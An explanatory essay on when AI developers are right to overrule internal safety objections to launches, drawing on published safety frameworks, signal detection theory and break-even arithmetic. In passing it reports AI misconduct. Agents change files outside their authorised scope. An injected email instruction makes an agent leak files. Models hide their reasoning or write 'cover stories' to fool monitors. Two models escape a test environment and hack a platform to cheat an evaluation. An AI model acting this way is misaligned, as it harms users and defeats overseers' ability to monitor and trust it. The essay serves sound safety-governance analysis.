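# When overruling an internal AI safety objection is the right call

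## What counts as overruling a safety objection

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models before releasing them, and some of their staff look for ways a model could do harm. Sometimes one of these people concludes that a release should not go ahead as planned. If the people in charge go ahead anyway, while the objector still objects and the reason for the objection remains, they have overruled an internal safety objection.

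Overruling a safety objection is sometimes a bad decision, but some objections are wrong, and a company that let every objection stop a launch would release very little. Two questions need separate answers. The first is when an override is right, given what the decision-makers know or should have found out at the time. The second is how anyone could tell after the launch whether it was right. The result alone doesn't settle this, because a reckless launch can end without harm and a careful one can end in an accident.

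### Launches and the people who object to them

A launch decision is a decision to give more people access to a model or to give the model more freedom to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the gravest risks, covers public releases, powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only employees will use, and changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. One model can therefore require several launch decisions, and some objections concern launches that the public never hears about.

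People in several roles raise safety objections. Evaluators measure what a model can do, such as whether it can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Red-teamers attack the model and its safeguards as a hostile user would. Security staff ask whether an outsider could steal the model, or whether the model could escape its test environment. Policy staff check whether the launch complies with the law and the company's own promises. Outsiders have recently joined them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will examine its models and safeguards on site, under protocols that include one for resolving disputes. If one of these assessors raises an objection with OpenAI's decision-makers before a launch, it presents the same problem as an employee's objection.

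An internal safety objection is a claim by someone inside the developer that a launch, as planned, carries a safety risk that should stop, delay or change it. A worry about the company's general direction does not qualify, however serious. In October 2026, for example, Financial Express reported on an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies from three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed. OpenAI said that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns; the researchers denied mishandling information outside established procedures. The letter does not count as an objection here because no particular launch was at issue. But it also claimed that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, some objections are never raised, and a count of overrides will miss them.

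### Who advises and who decides

Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among their shared elements. The details differ, and they matter for an override because they determine who can block a decision and who can only advise against it.

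Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff first run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, labeled "High" or "Critical". If it has, staff write another report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Leadership also briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, a practice that OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced in 2024. As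 a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, the directors must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. The *Update* (2026) from the advocates at Not For Private Gain calls this the most important of twenty concessions.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The company's procedure therefore allows leadership to override the group.

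The framework also covers only very large-scale harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with lesser harms, but an objection about one of them does not automatically go to the advisory group. For example, before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some testers voiced unease about the model's manner with users.

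It is not entirely clear how much of this still holds in late 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the 2025 text for how the company governs deployments. In late July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It kept using the framework's ratings in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported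 the same rating for another model in November.

In 2025 the advisory group was to review every deployment within the framework's scope, but in the November 2026 account OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The change could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that some launches no longer go through the group. In that case, an objector would need another way to reach the person who decides.

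Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, and created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the chief executive and that officer made the final decision together. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It covers governance, Risk Reports and external review, and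 includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council were to review and approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Later versions may have given that power to other bodies.

### What can happen to an objection

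Suppose a developer is about to launch an agent that reads and answers its customers' email. A red-teamer objects that an attacker can hide an instruction in a message and make the agent send out private files. The objection can have five outcomes, which people often confuse when they describe such disputes.

| Ending | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The objector hears an answer and drops the objection | The red-teamer repeats the attack on the final version, fails every time, and withdraws. |
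| Change | The launch goes ahead in a form that removes the reason for objecting | The company launches the agent without access to files. |
| Override with reasons | The decider knows that the objection stands, explains why it should not prevail, and proceeds | The chief executive launches on schedule and writes that the attack rarely works and that monitoring will limit the damage. |
| Sidelining | The launch proceeds with the objection unanswered, or unknown to the decider | A product manager leaves the finding out of the launch summary. |
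| Heeding by delay or cancellation | The launch stops or waits because of the objection | The company holds the agent back for six weeks while engineers close the hole. |

Heeding an objection means stopping, delaying or changing a launch because of it. Changes have their own row because they are easy to confuse with overrides. The company that removes file access has met the objection. If it had only added a warning to the settings page, the red-teamer would probably still object, and the launch would count as an override despite the concession.

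If the executive who wants the launch decides whether a change is enough, any override can pass for a change, and the company can truthfully report that it took every concern into account. The sounder test is whether the objector thinks the change is enough or, failing that, whether a competent person with no stake in the launch date does. Withdrawn objections need similar care, because a red-teamer may give up after the fifth meeting without having heard a good answer.

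An override, good or bad, is a decision to proceed, made by someone with the authority to make it, despite a known objection that has been neither withdrawn nor resolved. Sidelining often involves no decision about the risk. In the email example, the chief executive never saw the finding and so never judged how likely the attack was. If an executive knows of the objection and launches without answering it, the launch is both an override and a case of sidelining, and it is hard to defend as a judgment because nobody has offered one. Much of the anger about "ignored warnings" is about sidelining, and a general defence of overriding does not answer it.

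Even when a company heeds a safety objection, it can be hard to tell from outside. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, since the model was less inclined than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI clearly stopped the launch on safety grounds, but whether it was heeding an objection depends on whether anyone inside had objected to a planned release or the model had just failed a standard that everyone accepted, and the announcement didn't say which.

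### Three kinds of objection, three kinds of answer

What an executive must show to overrule an objection depends on whether the objector claims that a particular harm is likely, that the testing was too limited to tell, or that the launch would break a rule or a commitment. OpenAI's framework allows for all three. The advisory group can find that the safeguards leave too much risk or ask for more evaluation, and any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework.

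A harm objection to the email agent would be that attackers will find the vulnerability and exploit it. To answer it, an executive has to argue that the harm is less likely, smaller or easier to reverse than the red-teamer thinks, or that the benefits of releasing the agent outweigh the risk. Praising the thoroughness of the testing doesn't answer the objection unless the tests are relevant to that attack.

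The evidence objection is that the team tested the agent for only two days and only in English. Replying that the tests found nothing wrong doesn't answer it, because that assumes the tests were thorough enough to find problems, which the objector disputes. The developer can answer it better by running the missing tests, showing that other evidence fills the gap, or limiting the launch so that a mistake would do little damage. It can also assume the worse case and protect against it. OpenAI reports having done this when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, treating the model as if it had.

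A rule objection might be that the company promised its customers an outside security test before any launch of this sort, and no test has taken place. The objection stands even if the agent is probably safe. People make commitments in advance because they expect to be tempted to break them later, when the deadline is close and the danger looks small. The executive can show that the promise does not cover this launch, keep the promise, or change it openly before launching. OpenAI has written one such exception into its framework. If a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

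A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how one launch can draw more than one kind of objection. The critics were outsiders, but employees make the same sort of arguments. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company in February 2026 of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the safeguards guard against a model acting against its developer's intentions. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not.

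That reply addresses the rule objection, but the framework's wording favours the watchdog's reading without settling the dispute. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but the neighbouring list of required safeguards does not include it as a condition. The Midas Project also raised an evidence objection, that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Even if OpenAI read the rule correctly, it would still be unclear whether the tests were good enough. Neither objection required anyone to show that the model was likely to cause a disaster, so the model doing no harm afterwards would not refute them.

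Anthropic's revision of its policy also changes how an employee can argue a safety objection. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the group Encode, that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. It also includes chief executive Dario Amodei's response to Calvin's wider criticism. In 2025, an employee who thought the protections for a new model were inadequate could cite the pledge to pause. The same employee must now rely more on arguments about how likely the harm is, or how little the tests have shown, and both leave much more to the judgment of whoever decides.

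## False alarms, overcaution and the threshold for heeding a warning

Arithmetic can help an executive judge whether a possible harm justifies a delay. Suppose a company is about to launch an agent that carries out tasks on its customers' computers. An evaluator finds that the agent sometimes acts outside its authorised scope, for instance by changing files nobody asked it to touch, and she asks for a six-week delay. The executive remembers similar objections, most of which were false alarms. How much that record should count against the new objection depends on how often evaluators object when nothing is wrong, how often they object when something is, and how much harm a needless delay or an unsafe launch would do.

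### Why one threshold produces two kinds of error

Signal detection theory covers judgments like these. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has cancer or an aircraft wing has a crack. A warning is a hit if the danger is real and a false alarm if it isn't. Silence is a miss if there is a danger and correct if there is none.

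Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 45 is therefore diseased, but a reading of 25 could come from either group. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and treat some healthy ones. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more diseased eyes, but the doctor will then also treat healthy eyes with pressures between 20 and 30. If the doctor has only the pressure reading, moving the cut-off cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

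The same paper gives illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If radiologists order further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a 2% threshold, they find 95 and wrongly alarm 50.

Only better evidence reduces both false alarms and misses. In one experiment described by Swets and colleagues, six general radiologists read a set of mammograms unaided. Months later they read the same set with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer for each case. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share of cancers they found rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept finding 67% and cut their false-alarm rate to 8%. An executive tired of false alarms can likewise pay for better tests. Telling evaluators to be surer before they object costs nothing, but it leads to more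 misses.

### From an objection to a probability

Suppose that 2% of launches like this one would cause serious harm if they went ahead as planned. This is the base rate. Suppose also that the evaluator objects to 80% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 launches, 20 are dangerous, and she objects to 16 of them and misses 4. The other 980 are harmless, and she objects to 98 of them and stays silent about 882.

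She therefore raises 114 objections, and 16 of them concern a real danger. The probability of harm, given that she has objected, is 16 ÷ 114, or 14%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result directly:

p = (0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.14

So 86% of her objections are false alarms, mainly because dangerous launches are rare. She wrongly objects to only one harmless launch in ten, but there are 49 harmless launches for every dangerous one. The probability of harm is still 14% when she objects, seven times the 2% average, and about 0.5% when she doesn't.

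If a second evaluator with the same track record objects independently, the probability rises to 57%, but it hardly changes if he has only read the first evaluator's test logs. Swets and colleagues point out that including the same information twice distorts the estimate, so five signatures on a memo may be little more evidence than one if the signers all relied on the same tests.

### The break-even probability

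The right decision depends on the stakes as well as the 14% chance of harm. Let H be the harm and C the cost of the delay, in the same units (say, millions of dollars). Let r be the share of the harm that heeding the objection would prevent, which is usually below 1 because engineers may fail to fix the fault in six weeks.

If the company overrules the objection, its expected loss is p × H. If it heeds the objection, it pays C for certain and still faces the harm that the delay fails to prevent, for an expected loss of C + p × (1 − r) × H. Heeding is cheaper when

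p × r × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (r × H).

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even probability. Suppose the delay costs 2 and would prevent 70% of the harm. If the harm would be 50, the break-even probability is 2 ÷ 35, or 5.7%. The actual probability is 14%, so the company should heed the objection. If the harm would be 15, with the same evaluator and evidence, the break-even probability is 2 ÷ 10.5, or 19%, so the company should overrule the objection.

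Heeding the objection becomes the better choice when H exceeds about 20, or ten times the cost of the delay. An executive who accepts the other figures but still overrules the objection is therefore claiming that the harm would be smaller than that, and colleagues can ask why.

The next table shows how far each of the other inputs can move, one at a time, before the answer changes.

| Input | Value in the case | Heeding stays right at H = 50 if it is | Overruling stays right at H = 15 if it is |
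|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of serious harm | 2% | above 0.75% | below 2.9% |
| Objections to dangerous launches | 80% | above 30% | at any level |
| Objections to harmless launches | 10% | below 27% | above 6.9% |
| Share of harm prevented (r) | 0.7 | above 0.285 | below 0.95 |
| Cost of delay (C) | 2 | below 4.9 | above 1.5 |

Heeding the warning would still be right if either the delay cost twice as much or the evaluator raised twice as many false alarms. The decision to overrule is more sensitive to changes in the assumptions. If engineers could fix the fault in four weeks and the cost fell in proportion, to 1.33, the company should wait.

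The same reasoning shows how readily evaluators should object. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be when the danger is real than when it is not. The formula multiplies the odds against danger by the loss from a false alarm, then divides by the net gain from acting on a real danger. The threshold is about 3 when H is 50 (49 × 2 ÷ 33) and about 11.5 when H is 15 (49 × 2 ÷ 8.5). The evaluator's objection is eight times as likely when the danger is real (80% against 10%), so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

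Suppose the company delays every launch the evaluator objects to, and that she could be stricter or more lenient but not more accurate. Over 1,000 launches, the harm prevented minus the cost of the delays would be roughly as follows.

| Evaluator's threshold | Dangerous launches delayed | Harmless launches delayed | Net gain, H = 50 | Net gain, H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 of 20 | 17 of 980 | 296 | 51 |
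| As in the case | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 332 | −60 |
| Lenient | 19 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 39 | −427 |

Overcaution means heeding warnings when the expected harm prevented is smaller than the loss from heeding them. Delaying every launch she objects to in the original case is overcautious with H at 15 but not with H at 50. The lenient version is overcautious even with H at 50, despite a small overall net benefit, because its 199 extra delays stop only three dangerous launches. That rate of 1.5% is well below the break-even probability of 5.7%.

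An executive often has more than two options, and Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set several thresholds, each for a stronger action. Suppose the company could launch on time with an agent that reads files but cannot change them. This restriction costs 0.5 and prevents 40% of the harm. If H is 15, it prevents an expected 0.84 of harm, so it is worthwhile, but the full delay is not. If H is 50, the full delay is still the better choice. So even if a six-week delay costs too much, that alone does not justify launching the agent unchanged.

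### The smoke detector principle

People put up with smoke detectors that go off when the toast burns, because a detector that responded only to thick smoke would miss some fires. Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolutionary origins of disease, uses this comparison to explain why the body produces pain, fever and panic so readily. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, states the principle as an inequality in which an all-or-none defence such as vomiting should occur whenever the harm it does is less than the harm expected without it. This has the same form as the break-even rule. His later paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, presents the principle as an application of signal detection theory.

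When a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, a good policy produces many false alarms. If the harm in the worked case were 2,000, the break-even probability would be one in 700. The company could then be right to delay hundreds of harmless launches for each dangerous one it caught.

Even a long run of false alarms does not prove overcaution. Critics who cite OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as needless caution have to show more than that the feared harm never happened. They would have to show that, given what OpenAI could have known then, the harm was too unlikely or too small to justify the delay.

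The principle doesn't justify every alarm either. Nesse and Schulkin, writing about pain, argue that much pain that looks excessive is normal, because too little pain often does far more harm than too much. People who feel too little pain tend to injure themselves. But Nesse and Schulkin also suggest that repeated tissue damage lowers the threshold for pain, and that this adaptive response may help explain why people are vulnerable to chronic pain. After an accident, a company could similarly lower its threshold for delay until the delays do more harm than they prevent.

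### Whether false alarms wear people out

A false alarm causes the company one delay, but it does more harm if it also makes people less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers have looked for this "cry wolf" effect in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The analysis controlled for factors including the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Casualty records do not show whether people ignored the warnings.

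*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey, conducted between 2008 and 2010, of 804 residents of counties that had just had a tornado or a warning. The survey covered 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Residents would probably have noticed the false alarms if these had taught them to ignore warnings, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. The response rate was also only 11%.

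A larger survey found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) matched answers from 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States to county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Those who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to report taking protective action. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, with no measurable increase in anger.

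These findings weaken the case for a cry-wolf effect but do not rule it out. Lim and colleagues relied on respondents' own reports of their behaviour. About 30% of those respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm, so the false-alarm ratio may have varied too little for an effect to show. Casualty figures do not depend on self-reports, but they measure behaviour less directly.

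Forecasters have put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Lim and colleagues report that the false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes detected and the length of advance notice. Signal detection theory predicts this trade-off when the threshold for a warning rises faster than the evidence improves. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms when he spoke to the newspaper that published *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

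Executives differ from households in ways that could ease or worsen fatigue. An executive hears repeated objections from the same few people and is likely to remember the ones that came to nothing. But an executive can ask to see the agent's logs, while a household has minutes to act and can't inspect the radar data. Evaluators may also reduce fatigue by explaining what they saw. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of respondents understood a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% as a warning issued without good cause. The second group tended to think false alarms were more frequent, though the link was weak.

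In the worked case, heeding the objection remains the better choice even if false alarms cause considerable fatigue. With H at 50, heeding it prevents an expected harm of 4.9, against a loss of 2 from the delay. Since 86% of such objections are false alarms, each false alarm would have to do a further 3.4 units of damage to the company's future responses, more than the loss from the delay itself, before overruling became the better choice.

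### When caution does the harm

Delaying a product also harms people if it would have helped them. The clearest numbers come from drug approval, where a regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. The second error resembles heeding a false alarm. The usual standard limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few effective treatments, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%. By this calculation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much too strict about drugs for pancreatic cancer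 and somewhat too lax about drugs for prostate cancer.

An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the difference. They rated the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability, and rated the side effects of medical treatment in the same way. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and side effects 0.07. For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing out on a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as taking one that doesn't, while for a patient with prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

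The 2.5% limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the working paper and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a conventional trial, with the 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of approving an effective drug, would be optimal only for a disease with a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25.

These results depend on the working paper's strong assumptions that, before the trial, every drug is as likely to work as to fail, and that all drugs that fail have the same side effects. The exact percentages matter less than the finding that a single threshold for very different stakes is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise a regulator as too cautious or too bold without stating the harms on each side. The same applies to complaints that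 an AI company's safety staff are too cautious.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, cites the working paper as evidence that the FDA is far too conservative, but omits the diseases for which the paper found the opposite. Its point about incentives is a good one, though. When a regulator approves a bad drug, journalists can find the victims, but people who die waiting for a good drug go unnoticed, in an "invisible graveyard". A regulator that wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay.

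The argument that regulators are biased towards caution is a poor reason to think that AI developers are, because developers' incentives mostly discourage caution. A delay immediately reduces a company's revenue and lets competitors gain ground, while nobody records the harm it prevents.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The break-even rule works best when the harm is limited and reversible, when someone can estimate its probability, and when the same people bear the harm and the consequences of delay. Some of the most serious objections in AI meet none of these conditions.

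As the harm grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero. If H were a million, the company should wait whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in 350,000. A few weeks of testing an agent can't distinguish that chance from one in 35 million. An objector could then stop any launch by describing a large enough disaster, and the formula would not separate serious objections from fanciful ones. The executive has to ask other questions, such as whether the objector can describe a plausible route from this launch to the disaster, and whether some cheap measure would block it.

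The formula also omits the value of keeping options open, which matters when harm is irreversible. A company that waits six weeks can still launch afterwards, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. The case for waiting is therefore stronger than p × r × H suggests, provided that the company will use the delay to learn something.

The probabilities are often unknown as well. The 2% base rate in the worked case is invented, and a company launching a new kind of agent would have few comparable launches to count. Even a run of launches without serious harm reveals less about the true risk than it seems to. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the probability of harm after an objection ranges from 4% to 30%. The executive may still be able to decide, because the decision depends only on whether that probability is above or below the break-even point.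 With H at 50, the question is whether more than about one launch in 130 would cause serious harm. If informed people disagree even about that, the formula can't settle the dispute.

The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that dying patients may worry less about a drug's side effects than the company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. With an AI agent, the customers who want it early and the company that sells it would bear most of the losses from waiting. If the agent deletes or leaks files, some of the losses fall on people who never chose to use it and gain nothing from an early launch. Even if the total is correct, it does not show that the company is entitled to impose that risk on them.

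A company can also easily underestimate the total harm by counting only its own losses. Suppose the harm would be 50, but only 15 of it would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. Using 15, the company gets a break-even probability of 19% and overrules the evaluator. If it used the full 50, the break-even probability would be 5.7% and it would wait.

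## Grounds that justify an override and grounds that do not

Whether a reason for launching over an objection is good enough depends on how far it changes the figures in the break-even rule: the probability of harm, the size of the harm, the share of it that a delay would prevent, or the cost of the delay. In the worked case of the agent that changed files without being asked, with the harm at 50, the probability of harm was 14% and the break-even probability was 5.7%. A reason for launching on time would have to change the figures enough to put the probability of harm below the break-even probability.

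### Grounds that can be enough

The most straightforward ground is evidence that the objector lacked. Suppose the evaluator tested an early version of the agent, and engineers have since locked it out of every folder except the one the customer chooses. If her objection depended on the agent reaching other folders, it no longer holds. She will normally withdraw it once she sees the new results, so no override is needed. The hard case is when she sees the results and still objects because she expects the agent to find a way around the lock.

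The executive then has to choose between two specialists while knowing less than either. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on this problem, lists five things a layperson can go by: the specialists' arguments, their interests, their track records, appraisals of their competence, and whether other experts agree with them. Someone who can't follow the technical detail can still notice when one side answers every point and the other doesn't, though Goldman warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. He thinks track records may be the best guide, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only specialists can assess today, such as the date of a distant eclipse. An executive can get such a check sooner by asking both sides to predict how often the agent will get past the lock in 500 fresh trials, and then running the trials. In the worked case,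 the result would justify launching if it were at least 2.7 times as likely with a harmless agent as with a dangerous one.

An override can also be right when the harm the objector predicts would be small, noticed early and reversible. Suppose the company keeps a 30-day backup of every file the agent can open. A customer who finds a folder missing can restore it the same morning. But if the agent changes one figure in a spreadsheet, she may not notice until after she has filed her taxes, and a backup can't recall a private file that the agent has emailed to a stranger. If backups and early detection cut the harm from 50 to 10, the break-even probability rises to 29% and the company should launch, but the executive has to show that they would cut it that much for the mistakes this agent makes.

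Sometimes a safeguard would limit the harm even if the objector is right about the fault. NASA relied on such a safeguard in 2006, when it flew shuttle mission STS-121 with a plan for the crew to take refuge on the space station. For the agent, the safeguard might be a separate monitoring program that reads its written reasoning and halts it when it plans to leave its authorised scope. The monitor will probably catch many of the agent's mistakes if the agent is only careless, but if the evaluator suspects that the agent conceals its plans, the monitor will fail in the cases that worry her.

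That suspicion is realistic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent misaligned behaviour. An objector could accept that and still ask whether the guardrails would hold against a model that hides its plans. A lock in the operating system is a better safeguard than a monitor because it does not depend on the agent's honesty, although Mills's sources also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests.

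Once a company has met most of an objection, narrowing the launch can justify overruling the rest. Developers already restrict launches this way. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to more than 40 organisations instead of releasing it publicly because of hacking risks, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity features to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

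The restriction has to remove enough of the danger. The read-only agent in the worked case prevented 40% of the harm, but with the harm at 50 it would have to prevent about half before the company should prefer it to the full delay. The restriction also has to last. If the sales team can lift it a week later without another review, the company has only postponed the override. Restricting customers' access also does little to address an objection that the model might escape or be stolen, since either could happen before any customer has it.

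### When holding back is also dangerous

Heeding an objection can leave people exposed to a different danger. Suppose the version of the agent that customers already use has a security hole that the new version closes. A six-week delay would leave the hole open for that time. If the hole is about as dangerous as the fault the evaluator found, and only the launch can close it, the company has a safety reason to overrule her. It doesn't have that reason if engineers could patch the old version in two days.

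This argument is harder to apply to models that a company uses but does not sell. On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control such models, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

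An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pre-training (the first main stage of training) for a recent model to improve security. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the Axios report names none of the employees and includes no executive's response to the fear about profits, although Anthropic's statement about holding back comes close to one.

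Anthropic is right that internal models can be dangerous. International Business Times UK reports that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased model for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

But this is a poor reason to overrule an objection to a public release, and Anthropic did not offer it as one. A release adds the risks of outside use and usually leaves the internal risk unchanged. The argument would work only if the release made the model safer overall, perhaps because outsiders would find faults that staff had missed, and a small group of outside testers could probably find many of the same faults. Anthropic's point is a better argument against restricting a model to internal use.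 If an evaluator says that a model is too hard to control, giving it only to the company's own engineers meets only part of her objection. Researchers have warned that internal testing and use carry risks too, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

### Grounds that are not enough by themselves

A fixed launch date can increase the harm from delay, but it doesn't affect whether the agent is dangerous. The executive should say what would happen if the company missed the date. The harm could be serious if customers' old software stops working that day, but it is mostly embarrassment if the executive chose the date and announced it at a conference. In the worked case, the harm from delay would have to be about two and a half times as large before the date justified an override.

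Executives may also argue that a delay only loses customers, because a rival will soon release something equally dangerous and the harm will happen anyway. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent was talking about slowing American AI development, but the same argument can apply to one launch. If it is true, the delay prevents less harm and may cost more. Halving the share of harm prevented raises the break-even probability to 11.4%, which is still below 14%. But a rise in the cost from 2 to 2.5 would then be enough to justify launching.

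The premise that a rival would cause the same harm anyway needs checking. A rival's agent will not change files on this company's customers' computers unless those customers switch to it. The premise is more plausible for hacking skills, which criminals could get from whichever company releases them first. Even then, it matters how far behind the rival is. Anthropic expected other developers to take six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, and a rival that far behind is not a reason to reject a six-week delay.

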